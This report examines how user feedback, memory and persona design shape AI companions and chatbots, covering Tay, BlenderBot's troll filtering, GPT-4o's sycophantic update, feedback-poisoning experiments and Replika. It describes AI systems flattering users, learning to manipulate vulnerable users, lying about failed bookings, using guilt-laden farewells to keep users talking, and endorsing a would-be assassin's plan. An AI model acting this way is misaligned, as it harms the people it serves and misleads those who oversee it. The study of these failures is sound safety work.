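The researchers use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person feeling an emotion and that these representations help cause. They stress that this doesn't imply subjective experience. Steering shows that a representation influences what the model does, but this is poor evidence either way on whether the model feels anything, as are a character's own claims about its feelings.

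The safety risk doesn't depend on whether the model feels anything. Simulated desperation can still make blackmail more likely, much as simulated affection can make false reassurance more likely.

### Warmth without sycophancy

Sofroniew and colleagues also compared Claude before and after the second stage of training. They gave both versions a message from a user who had stopped talking to most people because the AI understood them better, and who asked it not to object. The earlier version expressed concern but said it was honoured, and suggested "maintaining our special connection". The later version told the user directly that their isolation was a warning sign. The "loving" direction was highly active in both.

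This is only one example, but it suggests that affection need not lead to flattery. Whether it does depends on what the model has learned. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on conversations that combine warmth with honest disagreement, as skilled therapists do, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. They leave open whether either approach would preserve both.

### Where a companion's persona begins

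In Gemma, "romantic" was among the five roles furthest from the assistant's end of the main direction. A romantic companion that plays its role properly would therefore normally sit low on the Assistant Axis, and its low position wouldn't reveal persona drift. Capping it at the assistant's usual level might make Mara the innkeeper sound like a consultant, which her users don't want.

Her company could try to build a separate axis for her by using her answers in place of the assistant's. This would require access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model from another provider usually lacks. Such a company could instead repeat her instructions during the conversation, which is simpler. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this would help, but they tested models that are now several years old, and newer ones may stick to their instructions better.

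The loss of accuracy in a real companion is also hard to estimate. Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models on general conversations, and more intimate material might have had a stronger effect. But large companies use more elaborate training and may have corrected part of the problem. Companion users may also rarely ask the kind of factual question the researchers tested. Sycophancy is harder to measure in advice about relationships or loneliness, where there is often no single correct answer, although the researchers found early signs of it there too.

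Keeping a persona stable is useful only if the persona is safe. Lu and colleagues could treat a return to the assistant persona as an improvement because developers had trained it to be helpful and harmless. If the unofficial copy of Ani's instructions is genuine, she is meant to be a jealous girlfriend. Stabilizing that persona would preserve the jealousy, and talking her out of it would count as persona drift.

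## Tay and GPT-4o: chatbots changed by their users' feedback

When training on users' messages or ratings changes a chatbot's behavior, the change outlasts the conversation and affects people who had no part in it. Microsoft's Tay is the usual example, although it is unclear how much Tay learned from its users. OpenAI's GPT-4o is a better-documented case, and its behavior changed without an attacker.

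### Tay's day online

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) describes it as an experiment by Microsoft's research arm and the team behind its Bing search engine. Microsoft gave Tay the persona of a good-natured young American woman and aimed it at people aged 18 to 24. On Tay's website, Microsoft promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*.

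Microsoft took Tay offline within 24 hours. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, it had by then tweeted more than 96,000 times, or more than once a second. The BBC's *Tay* called the resulting chatbot a "holocaust-denying racist".

On the Friday, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised on the company's blog. He wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one, and that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". Microsoft did not disclose what the vulnerability was. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016) reported that the company deleted as many as 96,000 tweets. That is almost everything Tay had posted, so the figure doesn't show how many were offensive.

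### What Tay repeated and what it may have learned

Some of Tay's offensive tweets required no learning, because users simply asked it to repeat what they had written. A screenshot of such a tweet shows only that Tay followed an instruction, even though the tweet looks like an opinion. A Microsoft spokesperson may have been referring to these requests when they told eWeek that some users had coordinated "to abuse Tay's commenting skills" (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*).

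Tay began by parroting users but ended up writing offensive tweets of its own, according to eWeek. The BBC blamed nurture rather than nature, which implies that users had taught Tay its views. This is possible, since Microsoft had advertised Tay as improving with use. But a leading question can also get an offensive answer from a system that has learned nothing from earlier users, and the data Microsoft used to build Tay may have contained offensive material.

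Someone could have tested whether Tay learned from the attack by asking it the same neutral question before and after, from an account that took no part. If the answer had become offensive even for that account, that would have been good evidence of learning. The tweets themselves are much weaker evidence. IBTimes UK reproduced one in which Tay told a user "i love feminism now". Although "now" suggests a change of mind, a program can write it without ever having produced a different opinion.

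The safest conclusion is that users made Tay repeat offensive material and may also have taught it some. Microsoft could have stopped the repetition by removing Tay's ability to repeat users' words or by checking each tweet before Tay posted it. If Tay was also learning from users, Microsoft would have had to restore an earlier version and control what later versions learned from.

### How Meta scored its raters

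Meta tried to build that kind of control into BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it released to American adults in August 2022. The paper *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) mentions Tay as an example of what adversarial users can do. Visitors to the BlenderBot website could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and after a thumbs-down they could choose a reason, such as rudeness or nonsense. The researchers planned to train later versions on this feedback in large batches, so no conversation would change the model's weights while people were using it. This gave them time to look for trolls, meaning users who give careless or deliberately false feedback.

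In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Ju, Xu and colleagues used a small task to test ways to find trolls. They trained a classifier on 200 messages labelled safe or unsafe by simulated users, with about ten messages per user. In the main test, half the users were honest and half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

The most successful method compared each user's labels with the predictions of a model that had not been trained on those labels. The researchers split the data into several parts, trained a model on all but one part, and used it to predict the labels in the remaining part. They repeated this until they had a prediction for every message. They then discarded all labels from users who disagreed with the predictions too often, followed by any other label that differed from its prediction.

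A gentler method gives each label a score that combines its own plausibility with the user's record:

$$\text{score} = \alpha f + (1 - \alpha)\, g$$

Here $f$ is the probability that the model assigns to the label the user chose, $g$ is the average of $f$ over the same user's other labels, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between $f$ and $g$. Suppose a user marks a message as safe but the model assigns a 70% probability to it being unsafe, so $f = 0.3$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the label gets a score of 0.6 if the user's other labels average 0.9, and 0.25 if they average 0.2. If the cut-off is 0.5, the researchers keep the first user's label and discard the second's, even though both users gave the same label to the same message.

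The table shows how often the final classifier was wrong.

| Method | All users honest | Half are trolls who give wrong labels | Half are "gaslight trolls" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use every label | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Discard suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Discard suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Discard both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Score combining label and user | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Discard every troll's false labels, using perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 5% |

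Discarding both suspicious users and suspicious labels reduced the error rate from 31% to 12% against ordinary trolls. When every user was honest, it raised the error rate by one percentage point because it also discarded some honest labels.

The same methods backfired against what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who post only subtly abusive messages and mark them all as safe. The researchers suggest this was partly because nobody had labelled such messages correctly, so the model had nothing to counter the false labels. A companion chatbot could face a similar problem if the only users who see a forbidden kind of role-play are those who asked for it, and they all like it, because nobody would rate it badly.

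Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, later used feedback from BlenderBot's real users. They classified about 30% of these users as adversarial, using a rough rule based on how many messages in a conversation a safety classifier had flagged. The adversarial users' ratings were still somewhat informative, since someone who insults a chatbot may still sincerely like a sensible reply. Paid reviewers approved of 81% of the messages that adversarial users had liked, compared with 77% of those they had not rated. In ordinary conversations, the figures were 92% and 85%.

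A model trained on all 94,428 user ratings could tell good replies from bad ones 80.7% of the time, and removing the least reliable users' ratings raised this only to 82.0%. A model trained on just 22,928 paid ratings reached 88.8%, although paid reviewers had also labelled the test examples, which favoured that model.

These methods all treat a rating as unreliable when it disagrees with the rest of the data, so they can't detect a bias that most users share.

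### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

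OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, published on 2 May, explained the training in more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies, and the weight of each affects how the model behaves.

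The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose that the total reward for an answer is

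$$\text{total reward} = \text{quality} + \lambda \times \text{approval}$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on users' approval. A flattering answer scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval, while a candid one scores 0.8 and 0.5. The flattering answer wins when

$$0.6 + 0.9\lambda > 0.8 + 0.5\lambda$$

which simplifies to $0.4\lambda > 0.2$, or $\lambda > 0.5$. Below that value, training favours the candid answer. Above it, training favours flattery, even though users' tastes and the quality of both answers are the same as before.

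OpenAI described both an extra signal for approval and a weaker main signal. The next table therefore also includes a weight for quality, which was 1 in the formula above.

| Change | Weight on quality | Weight on approval ($\lambda$) | Flattering answer | Candid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.960 | 1.000 |
| More weight on approval | 1.0 | 0.48 | 1.032 | 1.040 |
| Less weight on quality | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.900 | 0.920 |
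| Both | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.972 | 0.960 |

The candid answer still wins after either change alone, but it loses when the two are combined. An engineer who tested each change separately would find nothing wrong. These numbers are invented, and real training changes a model's behaviour more gradually. But OpenAI did test many adjustments separately before combining them.

### Why OpenAI's tests missed it

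The new model generally did well on OpenAI's prepared test questions, and the small number of users OpenAI gave it to seemed to like it. But the user test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal that had probably helped cause the problem. In the example above, users prefer the flattering answer by 0.9 to 0.5 whatever the value of $\lambda$, so sycophancy would look like an improvement in a test that measures approval.

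The safety tests that could block a release mostly looked for harm caused by malicious users, and none of the tests before release specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on its favourable numbers and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was behaving badly. It changed ChatGPT's written instructions late that night to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

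OpenAI then promised to change how it approves updates. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would treat problems with a model's personality or reliability as reasons to block a release, even when user tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions, let volunteers try some updates early, and base feedback more on users' long-term satisfaction. These are sensible responses, but they are the company's own commitments, and neither report includes measurements that would let outsiders check how sycophantic the model was before or after the update.

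Meta's methods for finding trolls would probably not have prevented this. The users who liked the flattering answers were rating them honestly, and they agreed with each other. A reliability score might even have made the problem worse, because if most people reward flattery, someone who gives it a thumbs-down looks unreliable.

### A model that learned whom to manipulate

An average can also hide harm to a small group. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. They trained the model on the ratings after each round of conversations and used the updated version in the next round.

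The researchers used four kinds of conversation. In one, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. In the others, they tried to book a trip, asked whether to try something risky, or discussed politics. At first, the researchers had every simulated user reward bad behaviour in some situations. The model had behaved well in almost all of these situations before training, but within a few rounds it was encouraging harmful habits and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded.

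Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other descriptions implied independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned this when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, if something else distinguished the two groups.

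A hypothetical example shows why training produces this pattern. Suppose that 2% of users are gameable, that good advice pleases 80% of ordinary users and 20% of gameable ones, and that harmful encouragement pleases 20% of ordinary users and 90% of gameable ones. A model that always gives good advice then pleases 78.8% of all users, and one that always encourages harm pleases 21.4%. A model that gives each group the response it prefers pleases 80.2%. That is only 1.4 percentage points better than always giving good advice, but training can still produce this behavior.

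This is manipulation by the definition used here, because the model gets approval by exploiting a weakness in how some users make decisions. The definition doesn't require the model to want anything. No user set out to corrupt the model, either.

With 2% of users gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Such tests can easily miss the change because they rarely describe a vulnerable user. A random sample of 100 users would have a 13% chance of including no gameable ones, and even a test that included a few might produce a good average score.

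Williams and colleagues also tried two safeguards. They mixed standard safety examples into the training data, but the harmful behaviour remained even when these made up 75% of it. The added examples also made the model look safer on standard tests. The second safeguard was to have another language model remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is less obviously wrong and harder for a filter to catch.

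The study's main weakness is that no real people took part. The researchers argue that their results matter if a small fraction of real users would reward harmful replies, which seems plausible. But each simulated user also came with a short description that made the groups easy to tell apart. Real users reveal their weaknesses less clearly, though a companion that saves months of personal conversation might have enough information to recognise those weaknesses.

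### Can one user change everyone's answers?

GPT-4o's update drew on many users' ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked whether a single determined user could change a model for everyone. They assumed this user could only write messages and rate the replies. They mixed the user's malicious ratings with ordinary ones, trained small open models on the mixture, and asked the models new questions to see whether the changes persisted.

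In one experiment, the attacker tried to make a model treat an invented animal as real, using 200 malicious ratings in a set of 2,000. The model chose the false statement over the true one 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a routine check would probably not have revealed the problem.

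Adding more ordinary ratings gave little protection against malicious ones. In an experiment with false financial news, 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false claim 73% of the time, compared with 34% without the malicious ratings. The researchers suggest that malicious ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings are mostly about other subjects and don't counteract them. If so, the number of malicious ratings matters more than their share of the total.

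These figures come from tests in which the model had to choose between two statements. When the researchers asked open questions, the invented facts did not appear in the answers, even with 5,000 ratings, 40% of them malicious. In a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, half of them malicious, the false claims appeared in 16% of answers. A single user could hardly supply half of a large company's ratings. With a different training method, however, false claims appeared in 5% of answers to open questions when only 200 of 2,000 examples were malicious.

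The attack worked much better when it encouraged something the model could already do. When 200 of its 2,000 training ratings were malicious, the model wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Every chatbot can already produce flattery and affection, so ratings may shift a companion's manner more easily than they teach it a new fact, though Hillel and colleagues did not test this.

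The experiments show that a user without special access can influence a model trained directly on ratings, but not that anyone could do this to ChatGPT. The researchers did not test commercial systems, which may limit ratings from each account, filter suspicious ones, or combine them with other signals. The dilution tests also used at most 10,000 ordinary ratings, far fewer than a large service can collect.

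### Memory: drift for one person

Memory is the intermediate case, since its effects outlast a conversation but normally reach only one user. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes systems that retrieve only the saved notes relevant to the new conversation. Others supply the same notes every time. *PersistBench* (2026) reports that the major assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, usually seem to do this at the start of each conversation, even when the notes are unrelated to the new subject.

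The model's weights stay the same, but its behaviour towards a particular user can change a good deal. Suppose Mara's app saves a note that a user dislikes criticism. In the next conversation she is gentler, the user responds warmly, and the app saves another note about how much he values her support. She can become more agreeable this way without anyone having to intend it.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American college students used a chatbot for their everyday questions, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models a student's full conversation history, a short memory profile drawn from it, an artificial conversation, or no context. They had the models give personal advice, using a method based on posts from a Reddit forum where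 people ask whether they were in the wrong. Another model judged whether each reply found any fault with the person asking.

Memory profiles made three of the five models significantly more likely to side with the user. Agreement rose by 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini. For these models, a short profile had a larger effect than the full history. For Meta's Llama 4 Scout, agreement rose by 25% with the full history but did not change significantly with the profile.

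Personal information may not explain the whole effect. Artificial conversations unrelated to any real user also made Llama 4 Scout and Gemini more agreeable, by 15% and 9% respectively. Some models therefore seem to become more agreeable because the conversation has gone on for a while, which is closer to persona drift than to personalization.

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a general effect. Jain and colleagues found some evidence of one, at least in certain models. Their results for the newer GPT 5.1 are more encouraging, since neither memory profiles nor conversation histories significantly changed its agreement with users. These results don't show how agreeable GPT 5.1 was without either, or whether OpenAI's new release process was responsible. The study used general assistants and a small group of students,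 so the effect could be quite different in companion apps.

Deleting the notes can reverse this kind of drift, but a company may not notice the drift because a test on a new account starts with an empty memory. Williams and colleagues warn that users could, deliberately or by accident, teach a model through its memory to behave harmfully only with them.

### What the defences cost

Weighting raters by their reliability helps against trolls who act alone. It requires a company to link each person's ratings over time, and some users would rather it didn't keep those records. It will also give less weight to some honest people with unusual opinions. Limiting how many ratings from one account can enter training is simpler and would make the attack in *LLM Hypnosis* harder for one person to carry out, although someone with many accounts could get around the limit. Neither measure helps when a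 large, honest majority of users rates flattery highly.

Paid reviewers can correct some of that bias, because they have less reason to enjoy flattery aimed at somebody else. Williams and colleagues point out that the model also usually knows nothing about the reviewer, so it can't tailor its reply to that person's weaknesses. But reviewers cost money, and they have to read conversations that users may have thought were private. They may also misjudge a reply that depends on months of earlier conversation.

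Tests for sycophancy address the GPT-4o problem most directly, if the company keeps them out of the training data. Otherwise, the model may learn to pass the tests without behaving better elsewhere. The tests also need to cover different kinds of users, including vulnerable ones, and accounts with saved memories. This quickly becomes expensive, because testing 200 situations with 20 user profiles takes 4,000 conversations for every version of a model. Someone must also decide how to distinguish kindness from sycophancy, and a strict test could block a model's release for comforting a grieving person.

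Delaying updates gives a company time to run such tests and to see how people feel about a model after the first few days. BlenderBot's batch training made this possible, whereas a system that learns during each conversation leaves no time for inspection. But delays also make users wait for improvements, including safety fixes. Longer trials don't guarantee a better measure of what is good for people either, since a lonely user may still be satisfied after six months with a companion that has helped them avoid everyone else.

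Rollback is the last resort, and it works only if the company has kept a good earlier version. OpenAI could restore one in about a day, but it lost any other improvements from the update and could not undo the effects of advice that people had already followed. Rollback also leaves in place the ratings and memories collected in the meantime. The company must remove those separately, or the next round of training may bring the problem back. If the sycophantic model told someone that a reckless plan was brilliant, and the app saved that opinion, the restored model will receive it in the next conversation.

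## Replika: manipulation between companion and user

Luka, a San Francisco company, launched Replika in 2017. Each user gets a single companion with a customised avatar, which Luka markets as "the AI companion who cares". *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) reports 30.7 million downloads and about 542,000 monthly users. That is fewer than one current user for every fifty downloads, so Luka has a strong reason to keep the users it has.

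Basic conversation is free, but Luka sells subscriptions and extras, which have included explicit pictures and a choice of relationship, such as romantic partner, sibling or mentor. Luka now puts more emphasis on practical help in Replika's App Store listing, promising that the app will remember users' plans, check in with them unprompted and nudge them to see their friends.

### How users shape a companion

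Replika users can mark any message as liked, loved, funny, meaningless or offensive. The app also sometimes asks whether a conversation makes them feel better, the same or worse. According to Replika's help pages, the answers improve the product for all users. One person's reaction can therefore affect other people's companions, through the kind of training that made GPT-4o sycophantic. When an update makes a companion seem like a stranger, Replika advises customers to keep chatting and reacting until it feels like itself again.

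In an undated post about safety, Replika's team at Luka acknowledged that upvotes can make the model too agreeable, even towards users who are trying to manipulate or abuse it.

Other people shape a general assistant into a companion using only words. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 of the top-ranked posts in a Reddit community of more than 27,000 members. Far more posts mentioned a relationship with ChatGPT or another OpenAI system (36.7%) than with Replika (1.6%), partly because Replika's users have their own forum. About 10% of posts described a relationship that grew out of using the chatbot for something else, and 6.5% described one that the user had sought out.

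One member advised others to tell the companion when it sounded sterile and to praise it when it got the tone right. "Do it consistently, and it becomes yours", the member wrote. Others ask the companion to describe its own style, save that description, which they call "voice DNA", and put it back into ChatGPT's custom instructions when the persona drifts. Another member planned to have the companion choose random numbers for her own mood, hunger and sleep quality, so that she would not be the same every day.

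Praise and correction work mainly through the context window, though some members describe this as learning. A saved description lasts longer because the user can use it in a new conversation or even with a new model.

Most of this isn't exploitation. A user who tells the system which tone she likes is giving it information, and OpenAI provides custom instructions for that purpose. But some members wrote files of instructions to get around ChatGPT's limits on emotional attachment, which makes them adversarial users even though all they want is affection. The study can't show how common this is, because the researchers saw only popular posts and used language models to help sort them.

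### The thin evidence on staged abuse

Little research supports the claim that some users insult or threaten their Replikas to see how the companions react. In a safety post, Luka mentions people who intend to abuse the model and announces plans for a measure called Relationship Bond, which would reward users for treating their companions kindly. The company presumably thought mistreatment was common enough to design against, but the post includes no figures or specific incidents.

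Academic work adds hardly anything. A 2025 paper on harassment by Replika, discussed below, cites an earlier scholar's remark that research on users' mistreatment of AI is lacking. The nearest documented example comes from a laboratory experiment in which a chatbot begged a participant not to leave. The participant replied that the chatbot was going to stop existing, and added "lol". This was one person's response to a provocation, and it doesn't show how many Replika users are cruel on purpose, or whether they are performing, angry or playing a part.

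Users could probably have raised Relationship Bond with kind words alone, like Ani's affection level.

### Unwanted advances

Many more people have complained about what Replika did to them. For *AI-induced sexual harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 English reviews of the app posted in the Google Play Store between September 2017 and October 2023. They discarded very short and very long reviews and used software to pick out 35,105 negative ones. GPT-3.5 then flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment, and the researchers confirmed 800 by reading them.

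In 22% of the 800 reviews, the companion carried on after the user objected. In 13%, it sent unwanted sexual pictures or asked for pictures of the user. Another 12% described flirtation that led to a request for money, often through a blurred image that only subscribers could open. In 11%, a safeguard failed: the companion ignored downvotes or the word "stop", or flirted with people who had set it to be a friend or a brother. Twenty-one reviewers identified themselves as minors.

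The 800 complaints are 2.3% of the negative reviews, and such complaints never exceeded 3% of a month's reviews. These percentages are a poor guide to how many users had the experience, because most people never write a review, GPT-3.5 may have missed some complaints, and the discarded long reviews probably included some of the most detailed complaints.

One reviewer guessed that Replika had learned its behaviour from other users, which is plausible. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, wrote that by August 2021 the app was running on a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that the company had tuned on user feedback. If people who enjoyed erotic chat upvoted it and everyone else rarely voted, training could have taught the model to flirt with users who wanted a friend. A single user's downvotes would have made little difference, as reviewers complained.

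The timing suggests another cause. Complaints go back to the app's launch in 2017, but Luka began using GPT-2 only in 2020. Complaints surged around September 2022, when Luka let avatars send selfies, including erotic ones from female avatars, and peaked that December, when Luka added erotic selfies from male avatars. (The paper once dates the peak to December 2023, which must be a slip, since its data end two months earlier.) A decision to sell sexual pictures explains these increases more simply than a gradual effect of ratings, and it also explains the requests for money.

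The claim that other users' ratings caused the advances is therefore still a hypothesis. The ratings may have made the model more flirtatious, and the selfies may have made the flirtation harder to ignore. Luka could test the hypothesis by training one model with the ratings of erotic messages and another without them, then trying both on new accounts set to friendship, but outsiders lack the data to do so.

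### The removal of erotic role-play

In February 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered Replika to suspend service in Italy because of risks to children, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy's Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika's Developer $5.6 Million* (2025). Luka, Replika's developer, then restricted erotic role-play. Complaints of harassment fell sharply, as Namvarpour and colleagues show, which means the company could have reduced them earlier.

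Users who wanted the role-play felt the restriction as a loss, and *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) describes their reactions as similar to grief. Luka later restored the feature for people who had joined before February 2023.

Users had few good ways around the restriction. They could follow Luka's advice and keep reacting to messages, but that can't bring back a reply that a filter blocks. Workarounds are easier to document among ChatGPT users, who rebuild a companion from saved descriptions after an update or move it to another service. About 17% of the posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied were about coping with updates and loss. One member wrote that a week without her companion felt as though someone had ripped out her heart.

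Replika's restrictions on sexual subjects also affected people who had no interest in role-play. One Google Play reviewer needed to talk about a personal problem that was partly sexual, but found that only paying customers could mention it, even though the app had offered sex to people who didn't want it.

The Italian case ended on 10 April 2025, when the Garante fined Luka €5 million after finding that the company had no legal basis for processing users' data and no system for verifying their ages. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Replika chatbot provider Luka EUR 5 million* explains that Luka's privacy policy referred vaguely to consent, contracts and legal authorisation, without stating which of them covered which use of data. Luka has described an age gate that requires users to confirm that they are adults, but this relies on the user's word, as Grok's did.

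The Garante's press release *AI* (2025) announced a second inquiry into how Luka trains the model. According to a note on the release, a court challenge to the fine was pending. The fine was for failures in handling data and checking users' ages, and doesn't establish that Replika harassed or manipulated anyone. The second inquiry could reveal more about the role ratings played.

### What companions do when a user says goodbye

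De Freitas and his co-authors examined the moment when a user wants to leave. Her interest may then conflict with the company's, because the company usually earns more if she stays.

The researchers audited six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion, and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers did this 200 times per app, using new accounts or fresh conversations, and two of them judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. They looked for six tactics: complaining that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something the user would miss, implying that leaving would hurt the companion, pressing the user for an answer, ignoring the farewell, and restraining the user in role-play.

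Five of the apps used such tactics in 37.4% of replies. PolyBuzz had the highest rate at 59%, followed by Talkie at 57%, Replika at 31%, Character.AI at 26.5% and Chai at 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none in 200 replies. Including it would lower the overall rate to 31.2%. Flourish's result shows that a companion app can let users leave without these tactics. The other five used them even in short conversations, so the tactics don't depend on a long relationship with the user.

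The audit has two weaknesses. The paper's abstract calls the farewells "real", but software wrote them, so the audit measures what the apps do, not how people respond. Its definition of manipulation is also broad. The most common tactic was a complaint like "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say only to be polite.

The researchers tested the effect on people in a separate experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each participant talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4, and then sent a farewell. Jessie answered with one of six prepared replies, chosen at random. Participants could then leave at once or continue for up to ten more minutes. The table gives the averages after Jessie's reply.

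| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Messages sent | Seconds stayed |
|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye with good wishes | 0.23 | 16 |
| She wants to say one more thing first | 3.60 | 98 |
| She grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 1.59 | 63 |
| She demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| She complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| She says she exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 |

The paper's headline figure, that manipulative farewells raise engagement "by up to 14×", matches the increase in messages sent after the most effective reply. The time people stayed rose about sixfold, to little more than a minute and a half.

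The comparison with a plain goodbye probably exaggerates the effect of manipulation, because almost any question invites a reply more than "Take care" does. When Jessie said she had one more thing to say, many people naturally asked what it was. A fairer control would have included a friendly question that applied no pressure.

Participants reported that they kept talking out of curiosity or anger, and enjoyment did not explain the extra engagement. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, three quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% replied politely. One told the pleading chatbot that it had been "more than enough". In the final experiment, manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others, especially when the chatbot was needy or coercive. Companies that use such farewells to keep users talking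 a little longer may therefore lose customers.

### Sixteen accounts from young adults

Longer relationships are harder to study in a laboratory. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had begun a romance with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories.

Participants described companions that ended almost every message with a question, repeatedly asked whether the user really loved them, or turned ordinary subjects into sexual ones. One woman's AI boyfriend, on the app BIMOBIMO, would block her after an argument until she won him back. The arguments used up her daily allowance of free messages, and then she had to pay. In the most serious incident, a Character.AI companion threatened suicide when a woman tried to end the relationship. She was frightened enough to avoid such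 relationships afterwards.

Only two of the 16 had used Replika. One of them decided to delete the app after her exams, but the companion's farewell made her doubt her decision. Earlier, when she told it she would like to go out and meet people, it had agreed that this might be good for her and added that until then she would always have it. That reply could be read as possessive or as kind.

Chen and Hiniker call such tactics "relationship-based deceptive patterns", features that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships in order to serve the product. They conclude that companies design companions to hold on to users, but their evidence can't show why the companions wrote what they did. The companion that threatened suicide was a character that another user had based on a mentally ill figure in a novel, so the threat may have come from its persona. The sixteen participants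 also chose which excerpts to share, and some had already posted publicly about their relationships, so the study can show that the pattern exists but not how often it occurs.

### Agreement with dangerous plans

A companion can also harm people by giving them what they ask for. Juneja and Lomidze tested this with nine invented users, including people with depression, post-traumatic stress and eating disorders, and a man from the misogynist "incel" subculture. A clinical psychologist reviewed the user descriptions, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played the users. Each had a paid Replika account in boyfriend or girlfriend mode and chatted about everyday matters before moving on to risky subjects. The test covered 25 scenarios and produced 1,674 pairs of messages and replies.

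GPT-5 classified 90.9% of Replika's replies as supporting or mirroring the user and 1.4% as refusing or setting a boundary. When a user announced a risky intention and Replika responded with support, GPT-5 classified the reply as harmful 71.8% of the time. Replika told a user who was withdrawing from other people, "You don't need anyone else." In scenarios about violent fantasies, 31.2% of its replies were harmful.

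Replika gave no harmful replies in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts. This may be because Luka, according to its safety post, uses prepared replies when it detects a mention of self-harm. The safeguard seems to work when the danger is explicit, but a user who is only cutting himself off from his friends doesn't trigger it.

Juneja and Lomidze report that 15.2% of all replies were harmful, although their figures for the separate users work out to about 14%. Both numbers are uncertain. GPT-5's safety labels matched a human's in 86.8% of the 250 pairs the researchers checked, but if about 15% of those replies were harmful, labelling every reply harmless would have matched in about 85%. The scenarios were also deliberately risky, so the rate doesn't describe ordinary conversations. The same test on Character.AI gave a harmful rate of 35.7%.

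*R v Chail* (2023), a criminal case in London, involved a real user who sought approval for violence. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the weeks before, he had exchanged thousands of messages with a Replika companion that he called Sarai. When he told Sarai that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and when he explained his purpose, it called this wise. Chail did not use a jailbreak to get this support, and Replika also supported most of what the invented users said.

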